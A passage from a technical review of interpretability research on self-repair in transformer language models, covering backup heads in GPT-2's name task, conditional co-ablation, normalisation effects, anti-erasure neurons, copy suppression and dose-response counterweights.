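This later component acts as an error detector, because it compares $x$ with the right value $u$ and supplies $u$ when they differ. The measurements don't show that the model contains such a detector. McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation as approximately linear, but they compared prompts on which the ablated layer had contributed different amounts. A switch that restored 70 percent of any lost contribution would produce the same linear relationship, because it would restore more on prompts that lost more.

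It is also unclear whether layer 20 replaces only the ablated layer's direct effect on the logits, or also information that other layers would have used. McGrath and colleagues say that answering this would require ablating several layers at once.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups without knowing in advance what they write. The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. Each remaining head $u$ is then ablated twice, once in the intact network and once with $S$ already removed. Its score is the growth in its effect:

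$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z$ is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and its subscript gives the heads removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as no change, which is appropriate because the probabilities stay the same.

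For example, suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80 percent and "John" 20 percent, and removing a head lowers only the logit of "Mary", by $d$. The size of this change is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times d^2 = 0.16d^2$. If $d$ is 0.1 in the intact network and 1 after the name movers are removed, the score is $0.16 - 0.0016$, or about 0.158. A head with $d = 1$ in both conditions scores zero, even though removing it has a large effect in both.

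Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with the removed heads, including interactions that involve two or three removed heads at once. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum without separating its terms. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 283 runs of the model, not counting the intact run, while measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567.

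Because $\mathcal{E}$ ignores the direction of the change, a head that begins to push against the right answer after the ablation can score as high as one that begins to support it. A high score shows that a head's influence grew, but a separate experiment is needed to show that the head compensates for the ablation.

### Recovering the known backups

Conditional co-ablation, with the three name movers as the primary set, ranked the eight backups identified by Wang and colleagues above most other heads. Gong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head; random ranking would give 0.5. The best standard attribution score measured only in the intact network reached 0.665. Measuring the size of each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. Comparing each head's effect before and after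 the removal therefore improved the ranking considerably.

Although the ranking has an AUC of 0.941, its top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups, and its top twenty include about six.

Other measurements in the intact network did nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by their attention from the final word to the right name reached 0.96. The backups put 19 percent of their attention on that name on average, compared with 3 percent for other heads. They already look like name movers before anyone removes a head. Gong and colleagues' proof that intact measurements can miss a backup applies only to perfectly dormant backups and to the measurements it covers.

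Some of that success comes from depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the score based on shared activity fell to 0.78 and the attention score to 0.79, while conditional co-ablation still reached 0.91.

Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by removing the name movers, so testing against their list favors methods that do the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact network alone. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, then excluded those that already contribute strongly. Five weak contributors remained, three from the original eight and two new ones, 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983. This suggests that Wang and colleagues' list is probably incomplete, and that some heads the method seemed to flag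 wrongly may be real backups.

### Controls for damage and normalisation

The growth in the backups' effects depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much damage their removal does. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in the harm that removal did to the task, the size of the change in the output, and the average layer. Using these trios as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This result is equally consistent with a controller that monitors the name and a passive head that reads the directions the name movers write to.

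Normalisation rescales activations after an ablation, which could also have produced the growth. Gong and colleagues recorded the scaling factors from the intact run and reused them after the ablation. With these factors fixed, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of the backups' growth, and it also made unrelated heads look more like backups.

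### Where the recovered logits come from

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 0.28, although these heads had directly contributed 2.52. The table splits the logit difference into direct contributions. The last group is the remainder after subtracting all the heads.

| Group | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
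| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLPs and everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled, but the other 133 heads compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. Their combined contribution went from opposing the right name to supporting it. This group includes the negative heads, which Wang and colleagues had already seen weaken or change sign. Describing the recovery as eight backups taking over from three name movers therefore leaves out about half of it.

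Head 10.6, one of the backups, puts 29 percent of its attention on the right name in the intact network but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the ablation its contribution triples to 0.21, but the increase replaces less than a tenth of what the name movers had supplied.

Removing the three name movers and all eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30. About half of the original preference for the right name remained, so other components must also be able to produce it.

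### A gradual response

Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps by multiplying their outputs by a number between 1 and 0. The table gives the logit difference at each step, the average size of a backup's output relative to the intact network, and the further loss from removing one backup as well. Removing the name movers completely lowered the logit difference slightly less here than in the main experiment.

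| Share of the name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Relative size of backups' output | Further loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

Each step increased the backups' output by nearly the same amount. A common threshold, like the toy switched backup's, would have produced a flat stretch and then a bend. The measurements are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they don't rule out separate thresholds spread evenly over the whole range.

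Removing a quarter of the name movers' output reduced their direct contribution to the logit difference by about 0.63, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.08. The rest of the network therefore made up nearly nine tenths of the loss, even though this was the smallest ablation tested.

The average size of the backup heads' output grew by only 15 percent, while their contribution to the right name tripled. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot change, so if the 15 percent is a plain average, the other six grew by about 20 percent. That is far too little to triple the contribution by itself, so the six heads must also have changed the direction of their output, for example by copying "Mary" more and "John" less. Normalisation would have added to the effect.

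### Freezing the backups

Part of the recovery depends on some of the backups changing their output after the ablation. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. (This equals the backups' direct contribution in the intact network only by coincidence.) If the backups' larger contribution after the ablation were a by-product that the recovery doesn't need, freezing them would not have lowered the logit difference.

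It is harder to say how much of the recovery comes from the backup heads. If nothing had responded to the ablation, the logit difference would have fallen to about 0.05, so the network recovered about 2.24. Freezing the backups removed a quarter of that, which is only half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown. This gap can arise because the final normalisation can still scale up a frozen head's output, and because later heads can still respond and take over some of its work.

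Freezing other groups of eight heads sometimes reduced the recovery more. Freezing the top eight by conditional co-ablation reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight heads whose activity varies with that of the name movers reduced it by 1.97, which is most of the recovery, though only three of them are known backups. Another eight, chosen by an attribution method, included no known backups, yet freezing them reduced the recovery by 1.36. Freezing groups chosen at random reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The known backups are therefore only some of the heads responsible for the repair. The negative heads are likely candidates for some of the rest, because freezing them would keep their opposition at full strength.

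### Adding the backups to the circuit

If conditional co-ablation finds the missing part of a circuit, adding the heads it selects should make the circuit respond to damage as the whole model does. Gong and colleagues measured how much removing the name movers lowered the logit difference in the whole model and in the circuit run alone. For a circuit without backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. Adding heads ranked only by their effect after the ablation reduced it further, to 0.18, although that ranking is much worse at identifying the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response without containing the right heads.

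Gong and colleagues also compared removing their chosen eight heads with removing the eight known backups, taking out the name movers both times. The logit differences on individual prompts differed by 0.99 on average. They call this a close match, but random groups of eight came within 1.24. The match was better for the whole distribution of predictions, where the chosen eight were about a third as far from the known backups as random groups were.

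### Other circuits and larger models

Beyond the known backups, the evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested whether a head's score predicts how much it contributes to repair, measured as the loss from freezing that head after an ablation. They tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small, each with three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average was about 0.20 for the name movers, 0.19 for induction heads (which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it), 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens.

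The agreement may be weak because most heads contribute almost no repair, so their ranking is mostly noise. It may also be weak because the score ignores direction. Either way, the high AUC for the name task doesn't mean that the score measures repair well in general.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed four induction heads and ten other heads at once. In every model, removing heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones, 6.7 times as much on average. Removing heads chosen by a standard attribution method did slightly more, 6.9 times as much. The test measures total damage, not how much a head's effect grew, so heads that were important all along also score highly. The results are therefore better evidence that the method finds important heads than that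 these models have backups.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures the response more directly. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten name-retrieving heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions by components other than those that suppress the name. In the Pythia models, other attention heads responded less as model size increased. Of the loss that weaker suppression did not make up, they offset about 80 percent at 410 million parameters and about 9 percent at 12 billion. Backups that are prominent in a small model may therefore do little in a large one, at least on this task.

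### Do the backups detect an error?

Freezing the backups as a group undoes some of the recovery, so they are not idle copies. They also aren't pure counterweights, because with the name movers gone they still contribute 1.68 towards the right name, whichever name that is. They can identify that name without the name movers because the sentence and the S-inhibition heads' record of the repeated name are both still available, and these provide the independent information that a controller would need.

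But having that information doesn't make them error detectors. Let $p$ be the name movers' contribution and $q$ that of the backups. If the response is roughly linear, as the stepwise experiment suggests, the values before and after the ablation give

$$q \approx 1.68 - 0.44p \approx 0.44\,(3.8 - p)$$

The form on the right is a proportional controller with a reference of 3.8. The name movers normally contribute 2.52, so the controller would be correcting an error of about 1.3 in the undamaged network, on sentences that the model already completes correctly. This estimate is rough because it includes the effect of normalisation and treats all eight heads as one. Still, a detector of missing heads should produce almost no output when no heads are missing.

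In the form on the left, the backups tend to write the right name on their own, and the name movers' output suppresses this tendency. For instance, once "Mary" is in the residual stream at the final word, later heads might attend less to "Mary" in the sentence. Removing the name movers would lift this inhibition in proportion to the signal lost, with no need for a detector or a comparison with a target. Ahmad and colleagues favour a reading of this kind. They classify seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit as counterweights, meaning that a head's support for the answer falls as the main signal grows.

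No one has established how the inhibition works. Wang and colleagues called the mechanism unclear in 2022, and Gong and colleagues' experiments show which heads respond and by how much, but not what those heads read. If the backups respond only to "Mary" in the residual stream, writing that name there by another route should inhibit them even with the name movers removed.

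## Normalisation and components that oppose the signal

An output can partly recover from an ablation even if every later head and MLP writes exactly what it wrote before. The final normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so if the ablation shrinks the stream, normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Other recovery comes from components that oppose a signal in the intact network and oppose it less when the signal weakens.

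### How normalisation restores part of a logit

Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $h$ the output of one attention head, which is one of the vectors that add up to $r$. Removing the head leaves $r - h$, whose squared length is

$$\|r-h\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + \|h\|^2$$

Suppose $r$ has length 10, $h$ has length 1 and $r \cdot h = 2.5$, so the two point slightly the same way. Removing $h$ reduces the squared length of $r$ from 100 to 96, and its length to about 9.8. Normalisation divides by the length, so everything left in the stream ends up about 2 percent larger than before. The stream shrinks even when the head's output is perpendicular to everything else in it. In that case $r \cdot h$ is 1, because $h$ is part of $r$, and the squared length falls to 99.

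For a head with nothing after it except normalisation, Rushing and Nanda express the change in the right token's logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the factors that normalisation divides by before and after the ablation. If the logit is 10 and the head directly contributed 0.5 of it, the first term adds about 0.21 and the second subtracts about 0.51. The logit falls by 0.30 instead of 0.50, so normalisation has made up two fifths of the loss. If the head had contributed only 0.1, removing it would raise the logit by about 0.1.

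Normalisation multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, apart from constant terms. It can therefore increase the gap between the top token's logit and the others, but it cannot change which token ranks first. If an ablation has already made "John" more likely than the correct name, "Mary", normalisation makes the model more confident in "John".

This step fits the definition of a control structure in one respect, since it measures the stream's size and brings it to a fixed value. But it regulates only the size, and the correct token's logit recovers as a by-product.

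The effect is easiest to isolate in Pythia-160M, where the attention heads and the MLP of each layer run in parallel, so only normalisation can respond to the ablation of a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head on a million tokens and looked at the 2 percent on which its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor fell on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

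### Incomplete repair on ordinary text

Earlier studies of self-repair used narrow prompt sets, such as the name task or factual questions. Rushing and Nanda instead resample-ablated individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text from The Pile, Pythia's training data. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the Llama models. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the main comparison covers the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

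Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, so removing one usually still caused a small, noticeable loss. Repair also varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, some heads showed clear repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. For one head with a substantial direct effect, that effect hardly predicted how much removing the head changed the logit. Rushing and Nanda had expected removing single heads to give cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues got from ablating whole layers, but the results were just as noisy. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

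They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, subtracted this sum from the total repair, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They then divided the remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on the same token and averaged the ratios, which gave about 30 percent across many layers.

The estimate depends heavily on how Rushing and Nanda handled extreme values. On some tokens the head's direct effect is close to zero, which makes the ratio very large, so they set every ratio below 0 to 0 and every ratio above 100 percent to 100 percent. An average of 30 percent could then mean that normalisation restores 30 percent of the loss on every token, or that it restores all of the loss on 30 percent of tokens and none on the rest. They mention the second possibility and treat the figure as a rough indication.

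They also describe the figure in two ways, as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. The two shares are equal only if repair is complete. If all mechanisms together restored 60 percent of a head's direct effect, and normalisation alone restored 30 percent, then normalisation would account for half of the repair.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Some of the remaining repair comes from neurons in the last MLP. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It resembles the weakening of late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues had seen, but in single neurons.

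When a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that repaired the most for each token was in most cases one that had been lowering the right token's logit and now lowered it less. The MLP as a whole usually supported the right token, so a study of whole layers would have missed this opposition.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in more than 40 percent of cases a single neuron replaced at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in the tested layers changed a little, in directions that largely cancelled out, so anti-erasure is only part of the repair in those layers. Anti-erasure also seems less dominant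 in Llama-7B, where only the top repairing neuron typically opposed the right token in the intact model.

Components can oppose a signal without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda took the output of a head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the stream that the same head reads. The head's direct effect then fell, and fell further when they added three or five times the output. They suggest that such heads write a signal that their task is done. The experiment shows a graded response to strengthening a signal, whereas an ablation removes it.

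### Copy suppression

The best understood opposing component is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads that lower the right name's logit in the name task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love", because words that have already appeared often appear again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head's output depends on what earlier layers predict, so it has little effect if they don't favour "love".

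This behaviour is visible in the weights. For 85 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96 percent, the head attends to the token more than to any other when the stream predicts it. These calculations use simplified inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on real text. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, the model's predictions changed 23.1 percent as much as when they deleted all of the head's direct output, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect.

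In the name task, the name movers predict the right answer, "Mary". Because "Mary" has already appeared, the suppressors lower its logit. When the name movers are ablated, the suppressors lower it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads, measured as their share of the total change in later components' direct contributions.

The backup heads respond to the same ablation differently. McDougall and colleagues compared the weights of the name movers with those of later heads and found opposite changes in attention:

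| Head type | When the name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers' removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Raises it more |

Both changes help the right name, but only the backups begin to do the name movers' job.

How strongly the stream favours "Mary" does not fully determine how these heads behave. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", then passed the result to the later heads' attention. Most backups hardly changed, so some other part of the name movers' output must inhibit them. Adding "Mary" to the stream along the direction that raises its logit would therefore probably not inhibit them. Even the suppressors depended only partly on the removed part.

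Copy suppression improves predictions in the intact network, so training can favour it even without any ablation. McDougall and colleagues don't know why the head formed. One theory is that the head prevents overconfidence, and removing its direct effect does turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Another is that it corrects crude copying by earlier layers. Under either theory, the repair of the name task is a side effect.

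### The dose axis

Anti-erasure and copy suppression both involve components that opposed a signal before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation generally works this way.

To test this, the researchers needed a scale for the strength of an intervention. They used pairs of statements that differ only in one fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and asked each model whether each statement was true or false. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the other statement in the pair removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right verdict.

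Let $a$ be a core neuron's activity on the statement at hand and $a'$ its activity on the partner statement. Their midpoint is $m = (a+a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activity with any value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The scale runs backwards from what the name suggests. A value of +1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For example, suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one:

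| Replacement value | $\lambda$ on the true statement | $\lambda$ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's own activity | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activity | −1 | −1 |
| 5, from an unrelated statement | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

In this example, zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be very large for pairs where $a$ and $a'$ differ little. In GPT-2's name task, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 gave doses outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40 percent of the sentence pairs, compared with 8 percent for 9.9.

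### Measuring a component inside the disturbed model

A later component's contribution can change with the dose, so Ahmad and colleagues measure it while the core is already disturbed. They do this in two steps:

1. They set the core to dose $\lambda$ and measure the margin, which is how much the model's logits favour the right verdict over the wrong one.
2. They keep the core at that dose and replace the later component's activity with its activity on the partner statement, whose core is also at dose $\lambda$ on its own scale. They then measure the margin again.

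The component's contribution $E$ is the first margin minus the second. $E$ is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes that verdict. The direct effect of disturbing the core is the same in both measurements, so it cancels out.

One example is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B whose output weights link it to the word "wrong". In the intact model, its contribution on true statements was −1.42. With the core fully reversed, the margin was 1.55, and replacing the neuron's activity lowered it to 1.08. The neuron's contribution had therefore risen to 0.47, so it now supported the right verdict, which it normally opposed.

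At $\lambda = -1$ the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a component that only opposes the core will push towards the right one. The neuron could therefore give that support without carrying any information about which statement is true. Its effect at $\lambda = 0$ is more informative, because the core then carries no such information.

### A line for each component

Ahmad and colleagues found that in the natural range, from −1 to +1, a component's contribution is close to a straight line:

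$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component is coupled to the core. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. The intercept, labelled "own", is the component's contribution at zero dose and may differ between true and false statements.

For the most strongly coupled neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and $\gamma$ is −1.16. Its contribution is therefore about −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core is reversed. Neutralising the core makes the neuron 1.16 logits less harmful, which would look like repair in an ablation study even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict.

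In four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, the researchers tested 81 components that the core could influence. Most were single neurons, and the rest were smaller parts of attention heads or MLPs. Of the 81, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

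The lines also predicted contributions at two doses left out of the fit, $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\lambda = -\tfrac12$, with $R^2$ ranging from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. The typical error was 9 percent of a component's range.

The average response is smooth and its slope is roughly constant, but the relationship is only approximately linear. A curve through the same three fitted points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error at the new doses, after weighting by measurement precision. Past full reversal the responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their lines.

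The weights partly predict the size of the coupling. For each component, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that the component reads. The closer the alignment, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. Still, it suggests that the coupling was already present in the trained network before the intervention. The same pattern appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

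The study sampled only components whose output weights strongly raise or lower words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". It would have missed a component that repairs the verdict without writing such words, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The main experiments also cover only one task, which the model answers with one word, and this further limits how far the results extend.

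### Why normalisation matters less here

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether normalisation could have produced these changes. If it multiplied a component's contribution by a factor $g$, the contribution would change by $(g-1)E_0$, where $E_0$ is its value in the intact model. Because $g$ is positive, normalisation could not turn opposition into support. They measured $g$ on 50 pairs in each of three models. For the three neurons they examined closely, normalisation accounted for at most 0.6 percent of the change within the natural range, and at most 4.5 percent under an intervention four times as large as a full reversal. In half of the comparisons for these neurons, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change.

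This result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. Deleting a head usually shrinks the stream, but replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on the partner statement may leave the stream the same size or enlarge it. In Qwen, the largest doses enlarged it on true statements, so normalisation made the remaining contributions smaller. Rushing and Nanda also divided by the ablated head's direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues divided by the change in one later neuron. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

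### The dose law in the name circuit

The GPT-2 name task is a useful second test because other researchers had already identified the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped these heads' outputs between sentences with the two names exchanged. Ten heads in their sample were late enough in the network to respond.

| Head | Role | Slope $\gamma$ | Follows the line |
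|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative head (copy suppressor) | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, though not one of Wang and colleagues' eight | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative head | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, slope near zero |
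| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, slope near zero |

Seven of the ten heads follow the line, and all seven have negative slopes. Head 11.10 does not follow it, apparently because it responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When the researchers also swapped 10.7's output, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. McDougall and colleagues had found a similar link between the two heads. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, less remains for 11.10 to suppress, so each can partly replace the other.

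The results for the weaker heads depend on how the researchers measure them. With the reference values they used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes. Head 10.6 has a slope close to zero in this experiment, but in another experiment its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers.

The two studies also differ on which heads matter most. Here the slope of 10.7 is more than three times the combined slopes of the six known backups in the table, whereas in the other study the eight known backups supplied about half of the logits recovered after the removal. The studies disturbed different heads in different ways. One measured each head's total effect, including its influence on later heads, and the other measured only direct contributions. The slopes therefore can't be read as shares of the recovery.

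### Standing opposition or dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same recovery as a reduction in opposition that was already present. A component can fit both descriptions, even though they sound incompatible.

Dormancy describes a component's contribution in the intact network, at $\lambda = +1$. Gong and colleagues call a backup perfectly dormant if ablating it there changes nothing. A standing coupling describes how the contribution changes with the dose. If own equals $-\gamma$, the line passes through zero at $\lambda = +1$ but has a constant slope, so the component contributes nothing in the intact network and more as the core weakens.

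One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral comes very close to this. Its own value is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093. It contributes almost zero in the intact model, but when the core is neutral it adds about 0.1 logits in favour of the right verdict. Someone running an ablation study would call it a dormant backup, but Ahmad and colleagues classify it as a counterweight.

The accounts do conflict over whether a backup ignores small disturbances and switches on after a larger one. Gong and colleagues measured a gradual response in their stepwise experiment, which favours a coupling that is always present but doesn't prove it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would be a counterexample to their account if it had almost no coupling in the intact network and became active only under ablation. They also accept that their results don't rule out such components elsewhere.

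"Opposition" is also a misleading word for most of the heads in the table. A counterweight is defined by its negative slope, whichever token it supports. Of the seven heads that follow the line, only 10.7 is a negative head. The others are a name mover and five backups, and the known backups as a group support the right name in the intact network. These backups contribute less when the name movers are strong, but that is different from pushing against the name. Explaining recovery only as released opposition fits head 10.7 well but leaves out what the backups add.

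Evidence from Rushing and Nanda suggests why the backups respond this way. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names in the name task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups therefore seem able to do the same job, but the earlier group usually does it first and inhibits the later one. The heads' abilities are redundant in this arrangement, and a coupling between them, present even without ablation, determines how much each head contributes.

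### The intercept as a reference value

A controller needs a reference, and only the intercept of the dose law could supply one. The reference probably does not come from the difference between a component's intercepts for true and false statements, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to information that bypasses the core.

At zero dose, let $a_T$ and $a_F$ be the component's activity on the true and the false statement, and let $w$ be the effect of one unit of activity on the "true" logit minus the "false" logit. On the true statement, the experiment replaces $a_T$ with $a_F$, so the contribution is $w(a_T - a_F)$. On the false statement, it replaces $a_F$ with $a_T$, but the correct verdict is also reversed, so the two sign changes cancel and the contribution is again $w(a_T - a_F)$.

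The intercepts can therefore differ only if the rest of the network responds differently to the same change on the two statements. Information from other routes appears in the average of the intercepts instead. When the core has the same value on both statements, $a_T$ and $a_F$ can differ only because something else in the stream differs.

For the strongest counterweights, this average makes a poor reference. We can rewrite the Qwen neuron's line as $1.16\,(-1.54 - \lambda)$, the form of a proportional controller with a target of −1.54. That target lies beyond full reversal, so a neuron controlling towards it would push the model towards the wrong verdict. The strongest counterweights in the other three models also have negative average intercepts. A much simpler reading is that such neurons passively oppose the verdict.

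The Mistral neuron is a better candidate. Its line is approximately $0.093\,(1.02 - \lambda)$, so its target is almost exactly the core's normal strength. It contributes almost nothing when the signal is normal and adds support in proportion to any shortfall, as a controller should. However, its correction is small. At full reversal it adds about 0.19 logits, while the model loses about 3.3 per statement. One of the 68 lines may also have crossed zero near +1 by chance.

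Even an exact match would not prove that the neuron compares two signals. It may just add a positively weighted input from elsewhere to a negatively weighted input from the core, and the two may happen to cancel on average. Researchers could check whether they cancel on each pair of statements, since the core's normal signal is stronger for some pairs than for others. A controller's target would have to change with that signal, keeping the neuron's contribution in the intact network near zero on every pair. If the balance is accidental, the contribution should be negative where the core's signal is unusually strong and positive where it is weak.

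## Later layers that shrink what earlier layers wrote

Researchers can disturb the residual stream directly instead of removing a component. They add a vector to the stream at one layer, or replace it altogether, and compare the later layers with those of an undisturbed run. The difference often shrinks from layer to layer. Later layers might detect and remove what doesn't belong, which would be a form of control. Or they might shrink most of what they read, so that a disturbance fades along with the normal contents of the stream.

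### Moving the stream to a new position

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 32 layers, on 1,000 short texts. To plot the stream, they reduced its 4,096 dimensions to the two along which it varied most across texts and layers. The stream followed similar paths through this plane for the different texts, from the first layer to the last. The researchers then ran the model on one sentence, replaced the stream at one layer with a point elsewhere in the plane, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

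After a replacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the stream tended to move back towards its undisturbed path, but after one at layer 0 it often ended up far away. Recovery was even worse after a replacement at layer 31, but that is the last layer, so almost no computation remained to bring the stream back. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model has stable channels that actively maintain the stream's path and may correct errors.

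Fernando and Guitchounts's experiment supports a weaker conclusion. They built each replacement from two coordinates and the average stream, which erased nearly everything specific to the sentence. Different texts follow similar paths in the plane of those two coordinates, so the stream can return to the common path without regaining the sentence's content. They also acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes.

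In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made a more targeted change in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They built vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" by taking the model's average state on sentences about the concept and subtracting its average state on contrasting sentences. They added a vector to the stream at one layer, then measured how much of the difference from the undisturbed run still pointed in the vector's direction at later layers. That amount decayed roughly exponentially, and they conclude that the network actively attenuates disturbances.

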